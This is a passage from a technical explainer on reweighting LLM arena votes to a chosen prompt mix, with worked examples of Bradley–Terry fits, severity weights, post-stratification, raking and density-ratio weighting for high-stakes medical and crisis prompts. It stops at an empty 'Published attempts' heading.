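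The opening example also shows why one vote per context isn't enough to tell which model has the higher average utility. In a second population, A has a 50.6% chance of winning each battle. One vote per context gives A 50.6% of the votes in both populations, but A has the lower average utility in the opening example and the higher in the second population. Two votes per context would distinguish the two populations, because A would win both votes in 28.2% of contexts in the opening example and 25.6% in the second population.

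Other pairs of populations would still look the same with two votes. If A's chance of winning in a context is p, the chance that it wins a particular w of d votes is

p^w × (1 − p)^(d − w)

which is a polynomial in p of degree d at most. Two populations therefore produce identical data if the averages of p, p², and so on up to p^d agree. The log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), are not a polynomial, so their average can still differ, and can even be positive in one population and negative in the other.

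The maximum size of this hidden difference depends on how closely a polynomial of degree d can follow the log-odds curve. Aiyer and Shao show that the error shrinks exponentially as d grows. To rank two models whose average utilities differ by a small gap, an evaluator therefore needs on the order of log(1/gap) votes per context. Each tenfold reduction in the gap adds roughly the same number of votes, which depends on β.

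The same number is also sufficient, because the log-odds can be written as an infinite sum:

ln(p/(1 − p)) = [p − (1 − p)] + [p² − (1 − p)²]/2 + [p³ − (1 − p)³]/3 + …

For example, p³ is the chance that A wins three votes in a row, so an evaluator can estimate it from three votes. With d votes, the evaluator can estimate the first d terms, and the remainder shrinks exponentially as d grows.

The method of averaging also affects how many votes each context needs. The obvious method estimates the utility difference in each context, caps it at the largest possible value and averages the results. The cap biases the estimate, so this method needs on the order of 1/gap² votes per context. One of Aiyer and Shao's better methods draws a random number of votes for each context and gives long runs of wins extra weight. It needs only a constant number per context on average, although some contexts need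 more.

Arena doesn't collect votes like this, and its early users cast fewer than three votes each on average. Asking users to vote again on the same two answers would not be enough, because they would probably remember their first vote. Showing them new answers from the same models would help, but they would then be judging different texts.

### A test on Arena data

Aiyer and Shao also tried their methods on LMArena's release of 140,000 conversations from April to July 2025. They sorted the prompts into 30 clusters by meaning and fitted a separate Bradley–Terry model to the votes in each. They then selected five models with enough battles in every cluster: Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Qwen3-235B and Mistral Medium.

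They used the cluster scores to build an artificial population, keeping each model's pattern of strengths and weaknesses but setting the average utilities themselves, at 0.510, 0.505, 0.500, 0.495 and 0.490. Next they searched for the mix of clusters that would make it hardest for the obvious method to recover the ranking. No cluster's share could grow or shrink more than fivefold, and every model's average utility had to stay the same. Finally, they moved step by step from Arena's actual mix to the hard one.

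The obvious method needed only one vote per context until the mix was more than 80% of the way to the hard mix. At 90% and above, it needed 96 votes per context, while two of the improved methods needed at most four. The fourth method needed 16 throughout.

The average utilities never changed, so the correct ranking didn't change. The test compares algorithms and provides no evidence about whether Arena's rankings would change with a different prompt mix.

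The test was also fairly undemanding. With β set to 1 and utilities between 0 and 1, every win rate lies between 27% and 73%, where the logistic curve is almost straight, so the test could not include a model that wins only 2% of medical battles. Some of the differences between clusters may also be noise, since a model needed only five battles in a cluster to qualify.

Even so, a reliable ranking required many votes. With the hard mix and 32 votes per context, the best method recovered the full order of the five models in 60% of simulations with 100,000 contexts, and in 99.95% with a million. A million contexts would take 32 million votes, more than three times as many as Arena's text leaderboard had in November 2026. But the gap between neighbouring models was only 0.005, equivalent to about one Arena point.

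### Assuming that preferences are symmetric

One vote per user can be enough to identify the option with the higher average utility if preferences vary in a regular way. *The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) makes the key assumption that users' utilities are symmetric, meaning they are as likely to lie a given distance above the average as the same distance below it. Votes then split evenly between two options with the same average utility, and otherwise the option with the higher average wins a majority.

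A pooled Bradley–Terry fit can still get the order wrong under this assumption. Aouad and colleagues show that, with normally distributed data, it gives more weight to users whose votes are close to a coin flip and less to users with strong preferences. Their alternative ignores the size of the fitted differences and chooses the scores that correctly predict the most votes. In a simulation with artificial users modelled on real people, this reduced disagreement with the population's average preferences from 12% to 8%, even though they did not impose symmetry.

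Symmetry is a doubtful assumption for safety-relevant prompts, where a model may be slightly better most of the time and much worse occasionally. In an example from Aouad and colleagues where symmetry fails, 70% of users gain 1 unit of utility from an option and the other 30% lose much more. The option wins at least 51% of the votes however large that loss is. The sign estimator follows the majority, so it would also choose this option. It would likewise rank A first in the opening example, because A has a 50.6% win rate.

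### Naming the mix and the quantity

The choice of average also changes how much weight a category needs before the order flips. In the opening example, A stays ahead until medical prompts make up 11.1% of the mix (0.06/0.54) if the evaluator averages win rates, but only until they make up 5.8% (0.241/4.133) if the evaluator averages log-odds. With a target mix of 8% medical prompts, two evaluators could publish opposite rankings from the same votes without either making a mistake.

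Anyone who publishes a reweighted ranking must therefore state both the target mix and the quantity averaged over it. The average win rate needs the fewest assumptions and can be estimated from one vote per prompt. Average utility is closer to what a hospital would want to know, but estimating it from single votes requires assumptions that rare, severe failures are likely to violate. An evaluator who reports the win rate should also publish the results for each category, because an overall win rate of 50.6% doesn't show that A wins only 2% of its medical battles.

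## Which mix of prompts matters for safety, and who decides?

The right mix of prompts depends on the decision the ranking supports. A company that wants a general office assistant can weight each kind of prompt by how often people send it. A hospital, or a regulator that wants to protect the public, would start from those weights but count prompts more heavily when a bad answer does serious harm. A developer deciding whether to release a model also needs a mix of harmful requests and attacks, which are prompts designed to make a model misbehave.

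Even a hospital can't assume that its mix of prompts is mostly medical. Gu and colleagues found that when health professionals on Scale AI's platform asked for information, only 34.5% of their prompts concerned health and medicine. Staff and patients also ask different health questions, so the hospital has to decide whether it is choosing a model for its staff or for its patients.

Prompt frequencies are much less informative for attacks, because attackers adapt to the model. Suppose a model refuses 99 out of 100 wordings of a request for a phishing message and complies with the other. It scores 99% on average, but attackers who learn which wording works will use that one.

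OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) compares an October 2025 version of GPT-5 with the previous one, both on real traffic and on a deliberately difficult mix of prompts. It counts answers that fell short of OpenAI's guidelines. The last column follows from the pass rates OpenAI published.

| Conversations about | Fall in bad answers, real traffic | Fall in bad answers, difficult tests |
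|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar symptoms | 65% | 89% (from 73% to 8%) |
| Suicide and self-harm | 65% | 61% (from 23% to 9%) |
| Emotional reliance on AI | about 80% | 94% (from 50% to 3%) |

OpenAI chose the test conversations because models were likely to fail on them, and it warns that the error rates don't represent average traffic. The grading may also have differed, so the mix of prompts may not explain the whole difference between the columns. A developer looking for remaining weaknesses would learn more from the difficult tests, while a regulator estimating harm to the public would need the traffic figures.

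### What people ask in practice

The companies that run chatbots have the best data on real use. In *How People Use ChatGPT*, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues used automatic classifiers to sort a representative sample of consumer conversations. Practical guidance made up about 29% of use, and tutoring alone about 10%, according to United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*. Programming made up only 4.2%.

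Other chatbots have very different mixes of prompts. The Decoder's *Anthropic's new data shows AI skill builds over time* reports that coding made up 35% of Claude use in February 2026. It made up about a quarter of Arena's prompts in 2025. The companies define coding differently, but that is unlikely to explain an eightfold gap. Anyone who appeals to "real use" therefore has to specify which product and which users they mean.

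OpenAI now publishes a regular series called Signals. The newest release, *Signals individual data* (2026), runs to September 2026. For the original release, OpenAI sampled 100,000 messages a month and had a language model label them so that nobody had to read them. It weighted the sample so that each day counted in proportion to its true traffic, and added random noise to protect privacy. The series leaves out business accounts, users who give their age as under 18, and anyone who has opted out of letting their data be used for training.

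Signals has no label for high-stakes prompts. Its health label also covers fitness, beauty and self-care, so a question about a drug dose can get the same label as one about face cream. The published tables merge that label with tutoring and how-to advice. *40 million people now use ChatGPT daily for health questions* (Medical Economics, 2026) cites an OpenAI estimate that more than 5% of messages are about health care, including questions about insurance and bills.

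A better label wouldn't solve the sample size problem. A type of prompt making up 0.05% of traffic would appear about 50 times in a monthly sample, give or take 14.

Automatic labels can also be wrong. A study of users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, also titled *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), tested a classifier that sorts messages by whether the user is asking, doing or expressing. Only 35% of the messages it labelled "expressing" belonged in that category. A message like "I can't go on" would be classed as "expressing" because it doesn't ask for anything.

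Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) sampled a million conversations from March and April 2026 and cut them to about 639,000 so that each user counted once. A classifier labeled 6% of these as requests for personal guidance, such as whether to take a job. Health and wellness made up 27% of the guidance conversations, or about 1.6% of the total. That is a lower bound on the share of health questions, because the study excluded requests for plain facts.

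Anthropic found that Claude's users asked high-stakes questions about medication doses, infant care, immigration and debt. Its classifier rated 94% of legal questions as high or extremely high stakes, according to ThePrint, an Indian news site. But Claude's users aren't a representative sample of the public, and Anthropic checked only a small subset of the classifier's labels by hand.

A Stanford group studied how much was at stake in about 250,000 Claude conversations from April and May 2026. Captain Compliance's *Inside 750,000 Claude Conversations* reports that 56% of conversations with a task to carry out were consequential or high-stakes, including 12% that were high-stakes. Work counts as consequential if it affects others or is hard to undo, a much broader test than danger to health or life.

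Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) describes several limits of the tool used in that study. The tool drops groups with too few conversations, which hides rare prompts first. Anthropic also withheld groups covering 4.28% of the Stanford conversations, including descriptions of how users got around safeguards. The tool's summaries sometimes "assume the worst", partly because its instructions favour clear descriptions of harm.

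Conversations that show signs of a mental-health crisis are much rarer. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.05% of messages contained explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent, and that 0.01% contained possible signs of psychosis or mania. Some messages may be in both groups.

The shares are larger if one counts people instead of messages. About 0.15% of users active in a given week showed explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, which is about a million people given the 700 million weekly users in OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT*. Aiyer and Shao give each user the same total weight in their average, however many prompts that user sends, so a crisis message counts for less if it comes from a heavy user.

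False alarms can distort such small shares. If 500 messages in a million show signs of suicidal thoughts, a detector that catches 90% of them but also flags 0.1% of the rest will flag 450 messages correctly and about 1,000 wrongly. This makes the problem look about three times as common as it is. OpenAI acknowledges this difficulty and says its estimates may change materially.

### Weighting by severity

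A simple way to combine frequency and harm is to multiply each category's share of prompts by its severity, meaning how much harm a bad answer would do compared with a bad answer to an everyday prompt. Dividing each product by the sum of all the products gives the target mix. In this made-up example, an evaluator considers a severity of 200 for crisis prompts, and then 50.

| Category | Share of prompts | Severity | Product | Share of target mix | If crisis severity is 50 |
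|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday | 97% | 1 | 0.97 | 39% | 56% |
| Medical and legal | 2.5% | 20 | 0.50 | 20% | 29% |
| Crisis | 0.5% | 200 | 1.00 | 40% | 15% |

Suppose model A wins 54% of everyday battles against model B, 50% of medical and legal ones, and 42% of crisis ones. With a crisis severity of 200, A wins 48.3% overall and ranks below B, but lowering the severity to 50 raises its overall win rate to 51.1% and puts it above B.

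The shares matter as much as the severities because the formula multiplies them. OpenAI estimates that 0.05% of messages show signs of suicidal thoughts. If crisis prompts made up the same share of use, a severity of 200 would give them only 6% of the target mix. The evaluator would need a severity of about 2,000 to bring them back to 40%.

Neither company's data supply the severities. Anthropic's ratings put questions in order, but an evaluator can't tell from "extremely high stakes" whether to multiply by 20 or by 200. The harm also depends on the user. Some people told Claude they had turned to AI because they couldn't reach or afford a professional, and a wrong dose is more dangerous for someone with no pharmacist to correct it.

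A deeper problem with applying severities to votes is that votes record which model won, not how likely a model is to give a bad answer. That likelihood is needed to calculate a model's expected harm, which is the share of prompts in each category, times the chance of a bad answer, times the harm a bad answer does, summed over all categories.

Suppose model A gives a dangerous answer to 2% of crisis prompts and model B to 1%. Even if users always voted against a dangerous answer when the other was safe, this would lower A's win rate by only half a percentage point. If A also had a warmer tone and won 55% of the remaining battles, it would win 54% overall. Giving crisis prompts a severity of 200 would then increase A's lead, even though A gives dangerous answers twice as often as B.

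Severity weights therefore work better when applied to expert judgements of whether each answer was acceptable. These judgements are also uncertain, because the clinicians who graded answers for OpenAI agreed with one another only 71–77% of the time.

### Rankings that avoid fixed weights

An evaluator can leave the choice of severity to the reader by publishing the value at which two models swap places. In the example, that value is 97, so a reader who puts the severity of a crisis prompt anywhere between 150 and 1,000 can choose B without settling on a number. This works well for a buyer with two or three candidates, but Arena's 427 text models form 90,951 pairs. If the medical severity is also in doubt, each pair has a line of flip points instead of one. The evaluator still decides how to divide prompts into categories.

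Ranking models by their worst category removes the weights. A's worst result against B is 42%, on crisis prompts, and B's worst against A is 46%, on everyday ones, so B ranks first. This method suits attacks, because an adversary will look for a model's weakest point. But it treats every category as equally important, so a model could fall in the ranking because it does poorly on riddles.

It also penalizes models for bad luck. Suppose a model would in the long run win half its battles in each of 20 categories, but has only 100 votes in each. Its worst category will typically show a win rate of about 41%. Finer categories make this worse, and a model with more votes will look safer than an equally good model with fewer.

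*Pluralistic Leaderboards* (Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues, 2026) aims to place models favored by large minorities near the top. Suppose 60% of users rank six models a, b, c, d, e, f, from best to worst, and the other 40% rank them in the opposite order. A Bradley–Terry fit puts a, b and c in the top three, although 40% of users prefer d, e and f to all of them.

Their rule, called local stability, is broken if, for any k, more than 1/k of users prefer the same lower-ranked model to every model in the top k. The limit for the top three is a third, so the top three must include f. The limit for the top two is a half, so a and b can remain the top two.

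To build a list, the procedure picks a few models that suit many users, sets those users aside and picks more models for the rest. It repeats this in smaller and smaller rounds, then joins lists of increasing length into a ranking. The number of comparisons each user has to make is roughly proportional to k, and the procedure chooses each pair based on earlier votes, so it can't run on votes Arena has already collected.

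Haghtalab and colleagues tested it on artificial users whose tastes clustered around Arena's rankings for 20 prompt categories. When the users in each cluster mostly agreed, the Bradley–Terry ranking broke the rule for the top four and the top five. The new rankings never broke it. The mathematical guarantee is far weaker, because for a full ranking it allows a dissatisfied group to be about 64 times the 1/k limit, which doesn't constrain the top 64 places at all.

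For safety, the rule's main drawback is that it protects groups according to their size, regardless of harm. Even the exact rule doesn't protect a group of 2.5% of users until the list reaches 40 models, or a group of 0.05% until it reaches 2,000. The rule also protects people who make harmful requests. If more than a tenth of users preferred a model that writes phishing messages over every model in the top ten, the ranking would have to place such a model there.

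Another option is to publish several rankings. In *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading*, Moondra (2026) analysed about 89,000 Arena comparisons of 52 models. Five rankings together met a set standard of fit for more than 96% of the votes, compared with 21% for a single ranking. Language explained much of the disagreement. Rankings by language could help a Polish hospital find a model that Polish speakers like, but a prompt's language doesn't indicate how much harm a wrong answer would do. Rankings that fit the votes well therefore don't necessarily separate high-stakes prompts from the rest.

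Game-theoretic ratings address the problem of repeated prompts. In *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (2018), Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues treat evaluation as a game between two players. One picks models to get a high score, and the other picks tasks to get a low one. At equilibrium, neither player can do better by changing how often it makes each choice. Each task's weight is how often the second player picks it at that point.

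Suppose three models have these win rates against a fixed panel of rivals.

| Model | Everyday prompts | High-stakes prompts | Score at equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 40% | 52% |
| B | 50% | 55% | 52% |
| C | 45% | 50% | 47% |

The task player picks high-stakes prompts 40% of the time, because any other share would let A or B score above 52%. Copying each everyday prompt a thousand times would not change the result, because the same total weight would be split across the copies. *Re-evaluating Open-Ended Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Liu, Gemp and colleagues, 2025) extends the idea to language models with a game in which one player chooses prompts and two choose models.

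These weights reflect which prompts separate the models on the list, not which prompts are dangerous. If A's win rate on high-stakes prompts rose from 40% to 50%, the weight on those prompts would rise from 40% to 67%, even though the prompts would be no more harmful. A and B also tie, so the ranking doesn't help a hospital choose between them. Someone still has to decide which kinds of prompt belong in the game.

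### The case for and against an official mix

Without an agreed mix, each developer can publish the mix that favours its model. In the severity example, A's developer would choose a crisis severity of 50 and B's would choose 200, and both calculations would be correct. An official mix, fixed before anyone sees the results, would prevent this. It would also make scores from different evaluators comparable. A standard basket of goods does the same for inflation figures, even though few households buy exactly that basket.

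OpenAI (2026) already offers Signals to researchers and journalists as a "standardized, regularly updated reference point". An official mix could use Signals data, but OpenAI shouldn't set the weights for a ranking of its own models. The mix would also need data from other developers, and some way to include the teenagers and business users whom Signals leaves out.

However, a fixed mix would soon be out of date. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) found that people who began with a narrow set of uses later asked more questions about health and mental health. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reports that multimedia grew to 7.8% of ChatGPT messages worldwide, and passed 10% in Brazil and Colombia, after OpenAI released a new image tool in April 2026.

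Regular updates to an official mix could account for changing habits, but not for differences between buyers. A national average would mislead both a children's hospital and a law firm. Developers would also tune their models to the official mix, as they can with any known mix, and might neglect the prompts it left out.

The case for an official mix is strongest where a regulator sets a legal requirement, because every developer must then face the same test. Buyers would do better with results for each category, which they can weight themselves. In an official mix, the shares and the severities should come from different people. Statisticians can estimate how often people ask about overdoses, but how much an overdose should count against a thousand badly written cover letters is a value judgement. A public body should make that judgement openly, after hearing from patients as well as doctors,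 and publish the severities separately so that critics can replace them and recalculate the ranking.

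## How can existing votes be reweighted to a different mix?

Once someone has chosen a target mix, an evaluator can apply it to existing votes by counting some more than others. Pollsters do this routinely. If 60% of poll respondents are over 50 but only 40% of voters are, the pollster gives each older respondent a weight of 0.40/0.60, or two-thirds, and each younger one a weight of 0.60/0.40, or one and a half.

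The simplest case is a survey in which the statistician sets the chances of selection. Suppose a survey of farms includes every large farm but only one small farm in twenty. Each small farm in the sample then stands for twenty. Horvitz and Thompson (1952), in *A Generalization of Sampling Without Replacement From a Finite Universe*, gave a general technique for samples with unequal chances of selection. To estimate a population total, the statistician computes

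estimated total = Σ y_k/π_k

where y_k is the value for unit k, such as a farm's wheat harvest, and π_k is the probability that the sample includes that unit. Arena's weighting of model pairs follows the same rule, because the site itself sets the probability of drawing each pair.

People choose their own prompts, so nobody sets the probability that a visitor will ask about medicine. The evaluator can only compare each category's share of the prompts received with its target share. Post-stratification adjusts for the difference by estimating a result within each category and averaging the results, weighted by the categories' target shares.

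### A weighted ranking, step by step

The evaluator first sorts the prompts into categories and gives each category c a target share q(c). If r(c) is the category's share of the collected battles, every battle in it gets the importance weight

w(c) = q(c)/r(c)

A category that is ten times as common in the target mix as on the arena gets a weight of 10. The evaluator then looks for the strengths s that maximise a weighted likelihood:

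L(s) = Σ w(c_i) × v_i × [y_i ln p_i + (1 − y_i) ln(1 − p_i)]

The sum runs over all battles i, each between two models a and b. p_i is the Bradley–Terry probability that a wins, given the strengths s, and y_i is 1 if a wins, 0 if b wins and one half for a tie. Chiang and colleagues introduced the pair weight v_i, which is one divided by the probability of drawing that pair. If every w(c) equals 1, the formula reduces to their original fit.

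The fit for two models is simple enough to do by hand. Suppose models A and B have been compared 10,000 times, and a hospital expects half of its prompts to be medical.

| Category | Battles | A's wins | Collected share | Target share | Weight | Weighted battles | A's weighted wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 2,500 | 1,500 | 25% | 15% | 0.6 | 1,500 | 900 |
| Everyday | 7,000 | 3,640 | 70% | 35% | 0.5 | 3,500 | 1,820 |
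| Medical | 500 | 200 | 5% | 50% | 10 | 5,000 | 2,000 |
| Total | 10,000 | 5,340 | 100% | 100% | – | 10,000 | 4,720 |

Weighting lowers A's win rate from 53.4% to 47.2% and turns its 24-point rating lead into a 19-point deficit. Post-stratification gives the same weighted win rate, because 0.15 × 0.60 + 0.35 × 0.52 + 0.50 × 0.40 = 0.472.

An outsider could run such a fit today on the 140,000 conversations LMArena released. LMArena's Arena-Rank code separates data preparation from fitting, which makes it easy to compute many versions of a ranking. The released labels cover coding, mathematics, creative writing, hard prompts and instruction following, so the outsider would first have to identify the medical prompts.

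### Intervals for weighted votes

Weighted votes need a different calculation of the margin of error. Software that treats a weight of 10 as ten separate votes would count 5,000 medical battles in the hospital's ranking instead of the actual 500. It would report a margin of ±7 points, the same as before weighting.

The usual remedy is a "sandwich" estimate, the kind that Chiang and colleagues chose for Arena. It measures how much the votes actually scatter around the fitted win rate instead of relying on the formula's own prediction. For two models with a fitted win rate p, the variance of A's lead, in units of strength, is approximately

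Σ_u [Σ_i w_i (y_i − p)]² / [Σ_i w_i p(1 − p)]²

In the numerator, the inner sum covers all the votes of one user u and the outer sum covers all users. With hundreds of models, the numerator and denominator become matrices, but the calculation is otherwise the same.

If every vote in the example comes from a different user, the margin of error is ±16 points, so A trails by 4 to 35 points. The 500 medical votes account for about 95% of the variance, and the effective sample size is only about 1,900 votes.

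Repeated votes by one user widen the interval further. Someone who dislikes long answers will probably vote against them every time, so five votes from that person carry less information than five votes from five people. Suppose 100 users each cast five of the 500 medical votes, and the correlation between two votes by the same user is 0.2. The margin then grows to about ±21 points, so the interval now includes a tie.

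This correction is hard to apply to Arena's public data because, as Moondra points out, the data don't identify voters, and one person may have voted many times. The 2025 release does identify each session, a continuous conversation in which a user may vote repeatedly. LMArena found that about 70% of the votes in that release were the first in their session, and that the longest session had 118 votes. An evaluator can group votes by session, but the intervals will still be too narrow if the same people return for new sessions.

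Grouping changes only the margin of error. To stop heavy users from dominating the score, an evaluator can also divide the weight of each vote by the number of votes its user cast. *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (Sana, Wu and Wells, 2026) did this with human ratings used to train language models, so that each rater had the same total weight. The score then averages over people instead of prompts, which may suit a regulator better than a hospital that pays for every query.

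### Weighting votes or averaging category scores

An evaluator could instead fit a separate Bradley–Terry model in each category and average the scores by target share. In the hospital example, A leads by 70 points on coding and 14 on everyday prompts, and trails by 70 on medical ones. The average is

0.15 × 70 + 0.35 × 14 + 0.50 × (−70) = −20

which is almost the same as the weighted fit's −19. The two methods agree closely here because no win rate is close to 0% or 100%.

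With many models, the methods also differ in how they handle gaps. Suppose a new model has been in 2,000 battles, none of them medical. An evaluator who averages category scores will notice the problem, because the model has no medical score. A weighted fit still gives the model a score, based only on its coding and everyday battles. The hospital's ranking would then list it beside models that users had tested on medical prompts, with no sign of the difference. Anyone who publishes a weighted ranking should therefore list the number of battles per model in each category and leave out models that fall below a minimum.

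Separate scores are easier for readers to recombine, because they need only the published scores, not the votes. But each score can be very imprecise. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (Sargent, Sun and colleagues, 2026) looked at Arena's mathematics leaderboard in October 2026 and found that the top model's possible ranks ran from 1 to 29. A weighted fit has the same problem, because it gives the same few votes the same large influence.

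### When only the totals are known

Post-stratification requires a target share for every category. If the categories combine two traits, such as topic and language, the evaluator needs to know what share of the target prompts is medical and in English, medical and in another language, and so on. Often only the totals for each trait are available. A hospital may know that half its prompts are medical and that 80% are in English, but not what share is both.

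The US Census Bureau had this problem in 1940, when it began asking only a sample of the population some questions. According to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Deming, W. Edwards*, Deming and Frederick Stephan worked on how to adjust a table of counts from the sample so that its totals matched those for the whole population. They published their approach in *On a Least Squares Adjustment of a Sampled Frequency Table* (1940), and statisticians now call the procedure raking or iterative proportional fitting.

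Raking adjusts one trait at a time. In the table below, the evaluator first multiplies the two medical cells by 10 and the other two by 0.53, so that each topic has half the total. That leaves English with 57% instead of the target 80%, so the evaluator adjusts the language weights next. This moves the topic shares slightly away from half, so the evaluator repeats both steps until the shares stop changing.

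| Kind of prompt | Collected | After scaling topics | After scaling languages | Final share | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical, English | 3% | 30.0% | 41.8% | 40.9% | 13.6 |
| Medical, other language | 2% | 20.0% | 9.4% | 9.1% | 4.6 |
| Other topic, English | 52% | 27.4% | 38.2% | 39.1% | 0.75 |
| Other topic, other language | 43% | 22.6% | 10.6% | 10.9% | 0.25 |

Fienberg (1970), in *An Iterative Procedure for Estimation in Contingency Tables*, gave a simple geometrical proof that the procedure converges.

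Raking matches the totals but keeps the relationship between the traits found in the collected data. In the table, the odds that a prompt is in English are 1.24 times as high for medical prompts as for others, both before and after raking. If the hospital's patients ask medical questions mostly in Spanish while its staff write letters in English, the final share of each combination of traits will be badly wrong even though both totals are right. Little and Wu (1991), in *Models for Contingency Tables with Known Margins*, compared raking with three other adjustments for samples whose population differs from the target. No adjustment can recover how the traits overlap at the hospital if neither the totals nor the sample contain that information. A few hundred labelled prompts from the hospital would be a better basis than any of these adjustments.

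### Weights without fixed categories

A question about a child's paracetamol dose and one about the history of penicillin both get a weight of 10 because both fall in the broad category "medical". Instead of using categories, an evaluator who has a sample of target prompts can weight each arena prompt by how typical it is of the target.

This is covariate shift, in which the inputs have a different distribution in the target setting but the relationship between input and outcome stays the same. Shimodaira (2000), in *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function*, proposed multiplying each observation's term in the log-likelihood by how often such an input occurs in the population divided by how often it occurs in the sample. With fixed categories, this ratio is q(c)/r(c).

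Shimodaira also showed that if the statistical model describes the data correctly, equal weights are best in large samples and unequal ones only add noise. If the model is wrong, the ratio is the best choice. A pooled Bradley–Terry fit ignores the prompt, so it is wrong whenever the gap between two AI models varies from prompt to prompt. If A beat B equally often on every kind of prompt, the hospital could use Arena's ordinary ranking and keep its narrower intervals.

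For samples of moderate size, Shimodaira recommended a compromise between equal and full weights. Raising every weight to a power between 0 and 1 is one way to do this. In the hospital example, taking square roots lowers the medical weight from 10 to 3.2 and the medical share of the weighted total from half to 19%, which puts A back in front with 51.6%. The ranking is steadier, but it reflects a mix the hospital didn't ask for, so an evaluator who uses softened weights should publish the resulting mix.

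To estimate the ratio, one could model the distribution of target prompts and the distribution of arena prompts and divide one by the other. *Direct Importance Estimation with Model Selection and Its Application to Covariate Shift*, a machine-learning paper, advises against this because estimating a distribution is a hard problem in itself, and it estimates the ratio directly instead. A common way to do so is to train a classifier to tell the two sets of prompts apart. If it gives prompt x a probability p(x) of coming from the target set, the weight is

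w(x) = [p(x)/(1 − p(x))] × (number of arena prompts/number of target prompts)

If the two sets are the same size, a question about insulin that the classifier rates 80% likely to come from the hospital gets a weight of 0.8/0.2, or 4. A request for a cover letter rated 10% likely gets a weight of 0.1/0.9, or about 0.11.

The classifier may rely on features unrelated to what makes a prompt high-stakes. If hospital staff write in abbreviations, it will give large weights to arena prompts full of abbreviations, whatever their subject. It is also a problem if the classifier separates the two sets almost perfectly, because that means hardly any arena prompts resemble the hospital's.

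In *Fisher Random Walk*, Zhang, Belloni and colleagues (2025) tested density-ratio weights on comparisons between language models. They used five models, from Alpaca to GPT-4o, and 100 multiple-choice exam questions on each of five medical and biological topics. Each pair of models answered each question 100 times, and GPT-4 picked the better answer each time. They converted the questions into numerical vectors, reduced these to six dimensions and estimated the density ratio between topics.

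They then used comparisons on clinical knowledge to predict the results for college medicine. The weighted results closely matched those from actual college-medicine questions, while the unweighted ones differed noticeably. The same method failed to match the results for medical genetics. The clinical knowledge and college medicine questions covered much of the same material, while the genetics questions were more distinct.

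The test used an AI judge and exam questions, so it doesn't show how well the method would work with human votes. It also estimated average differences in score, not average win rates. But the failure on genetics still matters, because a general "health" label would cover all three topics. Zhang and colleagues checked their estimates, and an evaluator who reweights ordinary health prompts to represent questions about drug doses should do the same, using at least some votes on real dose questions.

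### Where the assumptions fail

Reweighting only changes how much existing votes count, so every kind of prompt in the target mix must also occur in the collected data. Statisticians call this condition overlap. Arena's data probably include some questions about drug doses, but may include none from a nurse who pastes in a patient's full chart.

Even with overlap, reweighting assumes that the votes within a category match those the target setting would produce. This is the least plausible assumption for a hospital, because **people who ask medical questions on an arena may differ from patients**. An arena visitor might ask about chest pain to see which model gives the more impressive answer, perhaps already knowing the right one, while a patient with chest pain wants to know whether to call an ambulance. They may write different prompts, and they may also prefer different answers to the same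 prompt, which weights based on the prompt can't correct.

Weighting makes the resulting error larger. Suppose A would win 55% of medical battles among the hospital's patients, instead of the 40% it won among arena users. In the collected mix, where 5% of prompts are medical, this 15-point difference would change A's overall win rate by only 0.75 points. In the hospital's mix, it would raise the win rate by 7.5 points, from 47.2% to 54.7%. A would then be the better choice, and weighting would have turned a correct ranking into a wrong one.

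Arena conversations also differ in form from those at a hospital that buys one model, where that model writes every reply. In the Arena, if one answer wins a vote, both models in the next round receive it as part of the conversation. LMArena found that Gemini models won less often in these later rounds than in the first, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet won more often. The decline for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash was smaller when the preceding winner was also a Gemini model. The first vote in each session may therefore be a better guide for the hospital than the later ones.

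Voters also change over time. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) argues from Chatbot Arena votes that people have come to expect more of language models. Keeping old votes on medical prompts helps make up for the shortage of new ones, but the old votes reflect the standards people had when they cast them.

An evaluator could also weight the voters. Sana and colleagues weighted raters to match US adults on seven traits, including age, education and religion, using only the totals for each trait. Models trained on the weighted ratings came closer to the values of a representative US panel than those trained on unweighted ratings. Training on a smaller group of raters, drawn by lottery to match the population, worked better still. Arena's released votes don't include this information about users, and even if they did, weighting by age and education wouldn't correct for the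 differences between curious visitors and patients.

The target shares must also be accurate and refer to the same categories as the collected shares. In 2025 LMArena changed the model that labels its prompts, which largely explains why the share labelled as instruction following dropped. The old classifier found 89% of such prompts, but only 57% of the prompts it labelled belonged in the category. The new one finds 70%, and 89% of those it labels belong. If a hospital used the old classifier for its own prompts and the new one for Arena's, the resulting weight would partly reflect the difference between classifiers.

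Even a single classifier can give extra weight to the wrong votes. If a classifier for high-stakes prompts were as imprecise as LMArena's old classifier, 43% of the votes given a weight of 10 would be on prompts that aren't high-stakes. The evaluator can estimate this error by having people check a random sample of the labels, and should check arena and target prompts separately because the classifier may be more accurate on one than the other.

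Finally, the weights assume that models are paired the same way in every category. In the hospital example, medical prompts make up 5% of all battles, but suppose they make up 2% of the battles between models X and Y and 10% of those between X and Z. A weight of 10 then raises their share to 28% for the first pair and 68% for the second. The hospital wanted 50% for both, and the scores of Y and Z would reflect different mixes of prompts.

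This can happen on Arena even though the site chooses the models, because the list of models and the prompt mix change over time. The risk is greater on Scale AI's Showdown, where one of the two answers comes from the model the user was already using. For example, if programmers favour Claude, Claude's battles will contain more code.

Calculating the collected shares separately for each pair would solve the problem, but few of Arena's 90,951 possible pairs have enough medical battles. Calculating them by month is more practical. Sargent and colleagues offer a more exact correction for sites that keep good records. They base pair weights on the probability of drawing each pair, which can depend on the prompt and on earlier votes. Their method assumes a fixed prompt mix, so an evaluator would still need weights that follow Arena's changing mix.

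### Published attempts

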